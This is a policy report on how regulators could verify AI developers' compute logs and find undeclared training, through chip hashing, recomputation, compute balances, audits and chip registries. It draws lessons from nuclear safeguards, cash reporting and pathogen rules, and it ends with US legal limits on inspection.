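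Supporters of a spending rule point to OpenAI's next major release after the veto of California's SB 1047, which relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. That release was o1, whose gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold but beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. A spending rule would cover the company's work on both. It would also avoid having to decide whether a small model counts as regulated if it is trained with a method that a regulated model invented, a question that gets harder as AI systems take over research.

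A company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that this would be obvious.

The table compares the remedies by whom they would cover.

| Remedy | Large company with an efficient model | Small group training a narrow model | Small group adapting a downloaded model |
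|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10²³ FLOP | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Threshold that falls as methods improve | Usually, if the regulator judges the rate well | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Threshold at a tenth of the largest run | Only if the run is among the largest | No | No |
| $1 billion in yearly research spending | Yes | No | No |

When someone modifies a downloaded model, a regulator can more easily reach the company that published the original than the person who modified it. Ansari cites work by Williams and colleagues, who would put duties on the original developers and give modifiers voluntary guidance before regulating modifiers directly. But a regulator can't use these duties to recall a model that is already public.

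Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models well behind the frontier. They see government restrictions on who may possess or use powerful models as a serious threat to personal liberty, and doubt such restrictions would work without close international coordination. They put more faith in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

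## How can a regulator tell whether the records are true and complete?

When a project is large enough for the law to require a compute log, the regulator must decide whether each entry is true and whether any jobs are missing. An entry is true if the job ran as described, on the chips and with the model that the entry names. Missing jobs need a separate check, because if a company accurately records 900 jobs and leaves out the 901st, every entry an inspector examines will be correct.

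Visiting the data center is of limited help. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

### Fingerprints on the chips

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what large clusters have trained. It relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from larger bodies of data. Even a small change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the data. A chip can therefore store a hash of a model's parameters as a fingerprint, without exposing the model. The scheme works like this:

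1. At random moments, software built into each chip computes a hash of the parameters in the chip's memory and saves it.
2. Inspectors pick chips at random and read the saved hashes.
3. For each declared model, the developer produces a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and copies of the parameters from various points in the run.
4. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the transcript and repeat the training from one saved copy to the next. Steps that a developer had made up would not lead from one copy to the other.
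5. Inspectors look for each chip's hashes in the declared transcripts. A hash that fits none of them suggests undeclared training.

Inspectors can't examine every chip, so Shavit works out how many they need for a 90% chance of detecting a violation within 30 days. A simplified version of the calculation has the same form as the formula for whistleblowers. If each inspected chip has a probability *q* of holding a hash from the hidden run, and inspectors examine *n* chips, then:

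chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, which supply 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If each chip saves one hash a month at a random moment, *q* is the hidden run's share of those chip-hours.

| Size of hidden run (chip-hours) | Share of the month's total | Chips to inspect for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 million | 10% | 22 |
| 2.664 million (DeepSeek-V3's main run) | 3.7% | 62 |
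| 720,000 | 1% | 230 |
| 72,000 | 0.1% | 2,302 |

The required sample depends on the hidden run's share of the total, not on how many chips the company owns. Inspecting 62 chips out of 100,000 would probably expose a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, while a small specialized model would take thousands of inspections. Saving hashes more often would reduce that number. If the run in the last row used 1,000 chips for three days, saving one hash a day would leave about three hashes from the run on each of those chips, and 230 inspections would be enough. But inspectors would then have to match 30 hashes from every chip they inspected.

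The calculation assumes that inspectors choose from a complete list of the company's chips. Shavit therefore adds a third element, monitoring the chip supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips. The scheme also works only if the owner cannot switch off the software that saves the hashes. No chip maker appears to have adopted the scheme.

### Repeating a sample of the work

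Inspectors can check any job in a log the same way, by repeating it, including jobs in which a model answers users. The test is fair only if the company commits to its account of each job before it knows which jobs the inspectors will choose.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a way for inspectors to check a company's computing work while the company keeps the data. Devices called network taps copy the data passing through a data center's cables and compute hashes of it. The inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they pick some at random, and the company has to load the matching data into a sealed computer on the site. That computer repeats the work and reports only what both sides have agreed to disclose, for example that the output matched and an approved model produced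 it.

Cankaya designed the system for rival governments that expect each other to cheat. A simpler system would probably be enough for a national regulator with the power to enter buildings and demand documents.

If inspectors repeat the computations recorded in 1% of the entries, chosen at random, they have a 90% chance of catching a company that has falsified 230 entries, but only a 1% chance of catching one that has falsified a single entry, even if that entry hides an entire training run. To address this, inspectors could choose entries in proportion to the compute they used, or the regulator could limit how much compute and data a single entry can cover.

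Such a limit would separate training from ordinary use quite sharply. A computer can repeat a model's answer using the user's text and the finished model, whose hash inspectors already have on file. A million tokens of text take up about two megabytes, so training on a trillion tokens needs about two terabytes of input. Splitting the training into small entries would not get around the limit, because each piece has to start from the parameters the previous piece produced. For a very large model, those parameters and the other numbers training tracks can fill 10 to 20 terabytes.

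Repeating a job exactly is hard because chips round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Verde* (2025), from the company Gensyn and academic collaborators, includes a working software library that fixes the order of operations so that different types of chip produce identical results. *Verde* was meant for customers who don't trust the companies they hire to run their computations, but an inspector whose chips differ from the developer's has the same problem. The loss of speed seems acceptable. Thinking Machines reports that making its computations reproducible slows them by about 5%.

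The two sides also have to agree on who supplies the computer that repeats the work. If the company supplies it, the inspectors may suspect that it gives false results. If the inspectors supply it, the company may fear that it will leak secrets. Limiting the speed of the computer's connection to the outside protects the model well. At one kilobit a second, a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years to send, but a page describing a new training method would take less than a minute. Cankaya proposes having several independently made devices repeat the critical calculations, so that neither side has to trust any one of them.

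Even a good system will produce some mismatches when no one is cheating. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. If faulty hardware or software spoiled one check in a million, inspectors would have several false alarms every day, and a company that was cheating could blame each real discrepancy on a malfunction. Cankaya proposes measuring the usual error rate before the system goes into service, and agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive inquiries that ends with a finding of either error or intent.

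### What exists in late 2026

The protected mode on H100 and newer Nvidia chips, known as confidential computing, already works on a small scale. Lucid Computing, a startup with about 50 people, is building software that uses this kind of protection to give a yes-or-no report on whether a chip is running a particular model or training one, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). Another company, Amodo Design, is developing recomputation. Free Times adds that neither method can detect training at a hidden data center, that both depend on the cooperation of the company under inspection, and that the US government considers verification tools too immature to support a treaty.

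In early November 2026, Anthropic released a different kind of tool, FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It produces a mathematical proof that a specific model generated a specific reply, without revealing the model's parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model, which takes about 39 minutes to prepare and lasts for roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and anyone with an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

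Producing the proof takes the AI chips 72 to 94 times as much work as processing the request normally. No provider would do that for every reply, but a regulator needs proofs for only a sample. If the regulator chose one request in 10,000 after the provider had committed to all its replies, the proofs would add less than 1% to the provider's compute.

FlashProve is still far from ready for a regulator to use. It covers running a model but not training one. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact, and that Anthropic has not announced plans to add it to its commercial services. The researchers tested it on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that uses whole-number arithmetic. They also compared this version with 192 replies that the model had generated using conventional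 arithmetic, and none matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. An honest provider using conventional arithmetic would therefore fail the strictest form of the check, and Ticong notes that the looser forms give weaker assurance.

Network taps look affordable at the edge of a data center, where relatively little data passes. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that they would add less than 0.01% to the data center's upfront cost. Taps between the servers inside must handle far more traffic, and Cankaya expects operators to introduce them in phases.

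Interest is growing quickly in how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. More than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss this at a workshop in May 2026 (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up this work. They are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but think the option will not exist unless the tools for getting such evidence are ready.

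### Check use first, or training?

Much of the current work concerns inference, the running of finished models. Supporters of starting with inference argue that it is simpler to check, and that an operator who can show that a data center only runs approved models has also shown that it is not training new ones. Cankaya considers forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to catch, and argues that a system that could detect it could also detect covert training. Until inspectors can verify training directly, they could examine the finished models.

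The argument for starting with training is that pre-training is a more regular computation than the mix of jobs in a commercial service, it uses the largest single block of a new model's training compute, and every later version of the model is built from its result. If inspectors can't establish where the original model came from, their checks on later versions depend on trusting the developer.

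Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into inference, which makes the inference-first approach less secure. A data center could truthfully show that it ran only an approved model, while a much smaller hidden cluster used the model's output to train a better one. Dean and Larsen's log has a field for inference that feeds into training, but the company fills it in itself.

A regulator could also make training physically difficult at sites that claim to do only inference. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, any one of several restrictions would probably make training with current methods infeasible, and developers might need at least a year to find a way around it. One is to erase the chips' memory every few minutes, before a partly trained model can leave. When Amodo Design first tried to prove that it had wiped a rack of AI servers, the process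 took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Moving the storage drives out of the rack might reduce the time to about 43 minutes, which is still too slow. Another restriction looks more achievable within a year: recomputation strict enough that less than 0.01% of the outgoing data could carry hidden messages.

The better approach depends on what the regulator wants to know. If training sites must be licensed, checking inference would be enough to confirm that an unlicensed data center is not training anything. It would reveal little about a licensed site, where training is allowed and the regulator needs to know whether the developer declared all of it.

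### The compute balance

To find missing entries at a known site, a regulator can compare the log with what the chips could have done:

unexplained chip-hours = installed chip-hours − logged work − idle time

A regulator can check a company's compute log against the total chip-hours its hardware could have supplied, much as nuclear inspectors keep a balance for uranium and plutonium. For example, 100,000 H100s can supply 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the log accounts for 63 million and the company can show that its chips were idle for 4.7 million, then 4.3 million, or 6%, are unexplained. At 40% of peak speed, those chip-hours would be enough for about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is nearly twice what DeepSeek-V3's main training run needed and more than half the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

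A regulator needs separate evidence for the number of chips, the work they did, and the time they were idle. Inspectors can count the installed chips or compare them with purchase records. The log records the work, and inspectors can test samples of it by recomputation. Idle time is the hardest to establish. Suppose the company claims that 7% of its chip-hours were idle, and that an H100 with its share of the server draws 1.25 kilowatts when busy and 0.35 when idle. If the supposedly idle chips had been working, the site would have used about 5% more electricity than the company's account implies. A meter for the whole building would register the difference, but cooling and changes in the kind of work could plausibly explain it. Meters on individual racks would be much more informative, because a rack that was supposed to be switched off should draw almost nothing.

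The balance doesn't detect false descriptions. If a company logs a secret training run as customer service, the chip-hours still add up. The balance also doesn't detect chips missing from the inventory, since they appear on neither side of the calculation. Inspectors therefore also have to test individual entries and get the number of chips from another source.

The balance can reveal smaller hidden projects if the regulator adds up the gaps over many months. Suppose honest mistakes produce an error of about 6% each month, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, after a year they would typically add up to about 21% of one month's compute (6% × √12). A hidden project that took 6% every month would add up to 72% of a month's compute, or 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because its gaps would not cancel out. A regulator that examined each month separately might dismiss each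 gap as an honest mistake.

### How small could an audit make the error?

Dean and Larsen propose that an outside auditor verify each company's account of how it divides its compute. They argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They believe additional measures could keep the audits' error to about 6%, even when companies have a significant incentive to cheat.

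The 6% figure for the possible error in a company's disclosure is an estimate based on an argument, not on audits. Its importance depends heavily on what it is a percentage of, which Dean and Larsen don't specify in their summary of the claim. In their example, a company under a limit uses 20% of its compute for work that makes models more capable. If the possible error is 6% of the company's total compute, the true share could be as high as 26%, nearly a third more than the company disclosed. If it is 6% of the compute in that category, the true share could be at most 21.2%. A company with 100,000 H100s could hide 4.3 million chip-hours a month under the first reading and about 860,000 under the second.

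Even the smaller amount is enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, so a regulator searching for undeclared training would need to follow up individual discrepancies even if the overall percentage looked good.

Dean and Larsen's diagram of the process marks seven weak points. Five are between the chips and the database, where work might go unrecorded or be recorded in the wrong form, and two are between the database and the published summary. They worry most about compute obtained outside the company and capabilities work classed as something else, because both can happen without anyone explicitly lying. They recommend that each disclosure state outright that the company is doing neither. Executives might still deceive the auditor, and employees might hide work from the executives.

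They would also attach legal consequences to the disclosure. The disclosure could start as part of the safety plan that California requires from the largest developers, and later move into financial reports or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect companies would then check themselves, since directors would want to be sure they were not signing something false. This seems most likely to work against a secret kept from the board. If the board knows about it, the auditor needs evidence from outside the company.

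### Looking for sites that have no log

An undeclared site has no records, so a regulator cannot check it by repeating entries or calculating a balance. The table lists outside evidence that might expose such a site. The sizes are rough, and those for satellite images follow Scher and colleagues' judgment of which sites a regulator could find.

| Evidence | Smallest site it might reveal | Has anyone tested it on AI sites? |
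|---|---|---|
| Chip sale and resale records | One server, if every transfer is on record | In part: US exporters report some shipments to five countries |
| Location checks on chips | One chip, if it is registered and responds | Nvidia has demonstrated software; no regulator appears to rely on it |
| Electricity use | About 400 H100s where the EU's reporting rule applies; elsewhere probably thousands | Utilities measure consumption routinely, but tests of methods for recognizing training have mostly used simulations |
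| Satellite images | Probably 10,000 chips; 1,000 is doubtful | Yes, on large sites whose owners were not hiding them |
| Procurement of other equipment | Perhaps several hundred chips | No systematic test appears to exist |

**Chip records.** A registry would list each advanced chip's serial number and owner, and require an update whenever someone resold it. Inspectors could then look for missing chips. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 H100s at a licensed site but moved 1,000 elsewhere. An inspector who arrives unannounced and asks to see 22 chips, chosen at random from the registry, has a 90% chance of picking at least one that is missing. The inspector would then know that chips had been moved, but not where they went.

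Without a registry, even specialists can only estimate who is using which chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third in April 2026, but revised the figure after building a new model of the supply. A registry would replace some of this guesswork, but it would start with a large gap because companies already own millions of chips. The regulator would also need to check the sellers' entries. ChinaTalk describes a scandal over diverted chips and espionage at Nvidia, the largest seller, that was still unresolved in late November 2026.

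Timing a chip's reply to a message can help prove where the chip is. A computer at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must have come from a chip less than 500 kilometers away. A delay in replying can only make the chip seem farther away.

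A chip's response time is good evidence that it has not left for another continent, but poor evidence that it is in a particular building. A company could move chips from a licensed site to an office across town without noticeably changing the response time. For a licensing scheme, it might be more useful to track when chips stop responding. If 500 chips from one site stop responding on the same day, an inspector has a reason to visit, although a power failure would have the same effect.

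By the end of 2025, Nvidia had privately demonstrated optional software for locating chips. Foreign governments may not welcome it. According to Free Times, China's distrust of such technology stems partly from a dispute that year, when US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely and Nvidia was rebuked. The location checks also depend on the key in each chip staying secret, and researchers have repeatedly broken into the protected areas of processors that hold such secrets.

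A power company would notice a new demand for 20 megawatts, but one megawatt, enough for about 800 H100s, could equally go to a factory or a large office building. The company's records show that a site exists and how much electricity it uses, but not what the electricity is used for. A site that generates its own power may not appear in those records.

Satellite images can reveal new buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations. Epoch AI uses them, together with permits and company documents, to track construction of the largest AI data centers, which shows that the method works when the owner isn't trying to hide the site. It works much less well when the owner puts chips in an existing industrial building, which may have had cooling equipment and power lines for years.

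Images and utility reports are more useful together. If images show a warehouse with new cooling units, the utility reports that the site's electricity consumption has risen from 0.5 to 15 megawatts, and no data center is registered at the address, a regulator has good grounds for an inspection. The site might still be a cryptocurrency mine or a bank's data center.

Purchases of supporting equipment could reveal a cluster of AI chips even if the chips came through an unrecorded resale. The chips need servers, fast network switches, optical cables, transformers and cooling equipment, all of which someone has to sell and install. An order for 125 eight-chip servers and the switches to connect them is hard to explain as office equipment. However, conventional data centers buy many of the same things, so the regulator would be looking for an unusual combination of purchases across several suppliers'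 records. A site with only one or two servers would not need any distinctive equipment.

A finished model sometimes contains evidence of the hardware used to train it. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those laboratories could have obtained only by renting or smuggling. Such evidence doesn't depend on the size or location of the training site, so it could expose training that every other method had missed. But it becomes available only after someone has released the model or given outsiders access to it, and it identifies the type of chip but not where the training took place.

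## What have record-keeping rules caught and missed in other fields?

Regulators in other fields have spent decades checking the records they receive and looking for unrecorded activity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits countries' accounts of their uranium and plutonium. US banks report large cash transactions to the Treasury. US laboratories must register with the federal government before holding certain dangerous pathogens, and must keep records of individual staff.

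### Nuclear material

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons agree to let the IAEA verify that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* describes the records this takes. Each plant consists of one or more "material balance areas". For each area, the operator records every transfer in or out, every measurement and every correction. At the end of a period, staff measure what is there and work out the balance:

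unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 200 kilograms, receives 800, ships 750 and finds 248 in its stores has 2 kilograms unaccounted for. If the material comes as separate items, such as fuel rods, the difference should be zero, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* treats anything else as a problem to investigate. Powders and liquids are harder to account for because every measurement has some error. A plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kilograms, while the IAEA assumes that about 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. The agency therefore also uses seals and cameras.

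In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and leftover waste that it presented. The composition of used fuel depends on how long it spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match each other and the reactor's history. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the samples matched neither each other nor the reactor's history. The agency told North Korea that it could not rule out undeclared plutonium, whether "grams or kilograms".

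The samples could not show where any extra plutonium was. The United States supplied satellite images of two structures missing from the declaration, both of a type used to store nuclear waste. According to a United Nations account, North Korea had planted trees to disguise them. Inspectors had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-story building, but later information indicated that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused a proper inspection, saying that the sites were military and objecting to the agency's use of information from a third party. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, and on April 1 the agency's board found it in breach of its agreement. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that a year later North Korea was unloading the reactor's fuel, and the agency warned that within days it would lose the chance to set aside the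 rods it needed to reconstruct the reactor's history.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research center at Tuwaitha twice a year, but the facilities they saw filled little more than a quarter of the site. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes what they missed. Thorne led one of the inspections after the war, when the UN Security Council gave the agency far wider powers. Iraq turned out to have nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some extracted from its own phosphate ore. The accounts at Tuwaitha could balance every year because this uranium was never entered in them. The Washington Institute, a think tank, counts thirty sites with nuclear activity, of which Iraq had declared one.

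Physical clues and intelligence led inspectors to the rest. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the first team noticed an enormous electrical supply and many identical distribution cabinets. As evidence emerged that Iraq was enriching uranium with giant magnets, veterans of the wartime US bomb program studied photographs of the buildings. When a later team arrived unannounced at a military camp, guards kept it at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment out the back. Another team seized payrolls and organization charts in Baghdad, which showed how large the weapons project was. Inspectors obtained these personnel records only because intelligence sources had identified the buildings where they were kept.

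The safeguards did make it risky to use declared material. Late in the program, Iraq started a crash effort to take highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. The agency later judged that this would have been a "blatant and readily detectable" violation. Air raids stopped the work in January 1991, so nobody knows how soon an inspector would have noticed.

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries can add to their existing one. Countries that adopt it must report on fuel-cycle research, waste and trade in specialized equipment, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Inspectors also get short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site, and can visit other places to resolve inconsistencies or check for undeclared material. The access to every building addresses what happened at Tuwaitha.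 A safeguards specialist interviewed for a training course by PNNL, a US government laboratory, says every part of Iraq's weapons program began there, at a site the agency already knew about.

Countries can decline the protocol or stop applying it. According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force by June 30, 2025. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021. Even with the extra access, the agency concluded for 2024 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 countries that had both a protocol and a comprehensive agreement. For another 61, it could draw that conclusion only about the material they had declared. An AI regulator could usefully state whether it has only verified the declared training runs or has also looked for undeclared ones and found none.

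### Cash

Since 1972, US financial institutions have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Each report names the person who brings or takes the cash and the person they are acting for, with addresses and identification numbers. Structuring a transaction to avoid the report is a crime even if the money comes from a legal source. Treasury rules from 1987 also require a bank to add up all the transactions across its branches that it knows are one person's in a day. One person's same-day deposits of $9,000 at each of two unrelated banks still produce no currency report.

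*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, is the fullest official study of what happens to these reports. It found that institutions filed about 167 million in ten years, and that law enforcement agencies opened 5.4% of them through the Treasury's main portal. Some agencies download the data to their own systems, but even including those, agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives 20.5 million reports for fiscal 2024. The volume keeps growing, partly because the reporting threshold has never risen with inflation. If it had, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and at least 90% of the reports would not have been required.

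Investigators search the whole database for a suspect's name, so a report that no one has opened may still be useful. GAO estimated that 91% of the agencies with direct access considered the reports important to their cases. The reports are much less useful for finding new suspects. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) traced about 35 cases a year to a currency report in fiscal 2020–2022, roughly one case for every half million reports filed. Few other agencies keep such figures.

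More recent numbers are higher. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes this kind of reporting, cites official data showing that 9.2% of IRS investigations began with a currency report, or about 240 of the 2,631 it estimates for 2025. The older and newer counts may define a case's origin differently. Both are far below the number of investigations in which such a report existed for the main suspect, which was nearly 67% of the total in fiscal 2025, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*.

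The threshold also works indirectly. Officials told GAO that criminals know about it and change their behavior, and banks can notice the change. In 1992 Congress authorized a second kind of report, for transactions that look suspicious. Banks now use it more than 900,000 times a year to report structuring, which means keeping transactions below the threshold to avoid a report. Dennis Hastert, a former speaker of the US House of Representatives, is the best-known example. He had been withdrawing $50,000 at a time to pay a man for his silence about past misconduct. When his bank asked about the withdrawals, he switched to amounts below $10,000, and in 2015 he pleaded guilty to structuring.

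A bank can also file a report that omits the person behind the transaction. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 after several laundering networks had used it for years. One network moved more than $470 million through the bank and gave bank employees gift cards. According to US prosecutors, hundreds of the bank's currency reports failed to name the man bringing in the cash. The Treasury had the amounts and dates, but a search for his name would not have found those reports.

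GAO recommended reducing the number of unused reports, dropping fields that investigators rarely need, and simplifying the rules for adding up transactions. Some reports combine so many people that investigators can't trace the money. One bank described reports with more than 750 parties.

### Dangerous pathogens

The US select agent program is the closest precedent for a mandatory personnel record in AI. It covers several dozen organisms and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Congress expanded it after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. A laboratory must register before it acquires a listed agent and get approval before it receives one from another laboratory. The FBI screens everyone who will have access, and each approval lasts at most three years. The laboratory keeps an inventory, a list of approved people, and a log of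 who entered the rooms containing the agents, and when.

Records like these exposed a violation at Texas A&M University. A worker there caught brucellosis from a listed bacterium in 2006, and the university knew but failed to report it. The regulator learned of the infection only after the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, discovered it the following year in documents it had requested from the university. Federal inspectors then found that people without approval had had access to listed agents. The government suspended the work, and the university paid a $1 million fine.

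The laboratory in Reedley, California, was not in any registry. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab* describes how Jesalyn Harper, a city code-enforcement officer, found it in December 2022 after she noticed a garden hose coming through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to have been vacant for over a decade. Inside were thousands of vials, some labeled with the names of pathogens, about 1,000 laboratory mice, and about thirty refrigerators and freezers running on improvised wiring. The owner had run a similar unlicensed laboratory in Fresno until a fire there. Several people worked in the Reedley building, and some later told officials that the operators had withheld their pay, but Harper inspected the building because she saw the hose.

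It is unclear whether the laboratory broke the select agent rules, which apply only to listed agents. The committee complains that nobody oversees privately funded work on other pathogens. It found that the laboratory's operators had bought pathogens from reputable US laboratories, apparently without any vetting. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the select agent program, reported no evidence of listed agents, but it relied on the labels and did not test the unlabeled vials. Local officials, however, reported a freezer marked "Ebola". The CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism, according to Newsweek. Han reported in the South China Morning Post that the committee ended its inquiry unable to answer essential questions about the laboratory.

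So the registry may have missed a laboratory it should have included, or the law may never have required this one to register. An AI regulator would face the same doubt about a small office full of chips. The FBI closed its inquiry after about two months because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property. A regulator that looks only for the largest violations could dismiss a small AI site just as quickly.

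### What carries over to AI

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate items with serial numbers, so opening stock plus receipts minus shipments should exactly equal closing stock. They are also harder to produce in secret than uranium. Iraq could extract uranium from its own phosphate, but no small group can make an H100, so a few companies have records of nearly every advanced chip, even if smugglers later moved it.

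Unlike uranium, chips can be reused. Uranium that goes into a bomb is missing from the store, but a chip used for an undeclared training run is still in its rack afterward. Counting chips can show that a company has moved some of them, but to detect misuse at the declared site, inspectors must account for chip-hours. This is weaker evidence than an account of uranium, because inspectors can reweigh a container of uranium if they doubt the first result, but they can't remeasure last month's chip-hours.

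Computing also leaves no physical record comparable to North Korea's nuclear waste. The plutonium and waste carried traces of the reactor's history that the government could not alter by changing its written declaration. A chip normally keeps no trace of last month's work, although the hashes in Shavit's scheme would create one.

Trained models resemble pathogens more than uranium because both can be stolen without changing the inventory. Copying a model leaves the original in place, and someone who steals a drop from a vial can grow more while the laboratory still counts the right number of vials. A material balance does little against either kind of theft, which is a good reason for the select agent program to put so much effort into screening people and recording who enters which room. An AI developer could keep the same kind of log for everyone with permission to copy its best model.

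The program's staff records work because a microbiologist can do little harm without access to a dangerous organism, so a list of the people with access covers most of the risk. AI researchers need no rare material to write code or invent a better training method, and they can do both at home. A personnel record modeled on the pathogen rules would therefore work for people who can launch jobs on a large cluster or copy a finished model, but it would do little to identify who is developing new ideas.

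Some authors reject the nuclear comparison more broadly. Scherer did so in 2016, arguing that people can write AI software without large, visible plants. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose nonproliferation as a policy for AI because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and falling costs keep letting in more developers. Both objections are strong for small models and for adapting downloaded ones, but weaker for training runs that need thousands of chips. Even for those runs, the comparison gives only limited reason for confidence in record-keeping, since Iraq kept nearly 400 tonnes of uranium off the books even though uranium is rarer than computing and leaves better evidence.

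Banking is a better guide to how a reporting rule would work day to day. If cloud companies had to report every customer above a low compute threshold, most reports would concern lawful work and few officials would read them. Officials could still use them to look up a company already under suspicion, provided the reports named its real owner. Reports based on suspicion would probably produce more leads. GAO estimated that 64% of agencies could have worked about as efficiently using suspicious activity reports without the currency reports. But disguised training is harder for a cloud company to recognize than a suspicious cash deposit is for a bank clerk.

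The Reedley case suggests that officials with no connection to AI might find small sites. Sixteen H100s need about as much power as ten ordinary US wall circuits can carry, so a tenant who installed them in an office would probably need an electrician and, in many cities, a permit. A regulator could teach building inspectors to recognize AI servers and give them someone to call, at very little cost. This would not catch everyone, since the operators in Reedley had rewired their building illegally and Harper could see the wiring only once she was inside.

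## What limits a regulator's power to demand, read and act on the records?

An inspector who suspects that a building holds undeclared chips still needs a legal right to enter it or to demand its owner's records. In the United States, the main limit on these powers is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Courts have applied it more strictly to inspections of business records than to requirements that businesses keep them.

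### Keeping a record and handing it over

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which underlies US banks' reports on large cash transactions, also made banks record who their customers were and keep copies of certain checks. Banks, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the law, arguing that a bank forced to keep records was acting as a government agent and so seizing its customers' papers. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the US Supreme Court rejected the challenge six to three. The Court held that keeping the records was not an illegal search because the government could get them only through existing legal process. It also found the cost to the banks reasonable and upheld the cash reports.

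The reasoning fits cloud companies fairly well. The justices thought banks were suitable record-keepers because they have a stake in the transactions and are easy to identify, and both are equally true of a company that rents out chips. According to the summary reproduced by Tax Notes, the Court held two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, that customers have no protected Fourth Amendment interest in their bank's records. A developer would probably have trouble blocking a subpoena for its cloud provider's invoices, although the Court has since made an exception for phone companies' records of their customers' movements.

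The Court took a stricter view of inspection on demand. Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* explains that the Court struck down the inspection rule in 2015, by five votes to four, because it gave hotels no chance to have a demand reviewed before they had to comply. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) says that the reviewer has to be neutral, but that the procedure may be closer to a subpoena than to a search warrant. The ruling was narrow, and Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides City of Los Angeles v. Patel* notes that hotels still had to keep their registers and that police could see one with the owner's consent or an administrative warrant.

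A US law that followed these two cases could require a company to keep a compute log and a personnel record, and let the regulator demand copies. The company could take its objections to a judge before it faced any penalty. A few weeks' delay for that review would do little harm if the company couldn't rewrite the log in the meantime.

Visits to count chips need to be unannounced, since advance warning would give the company time to bring missing chips back. Surprise visits are harder to arrange legally because the regulator would need consent or a warrant. A licensing scheme could make consent a condition of the license, but an undeclared site has no license, so inspectors would first have to justify the search to a judge.

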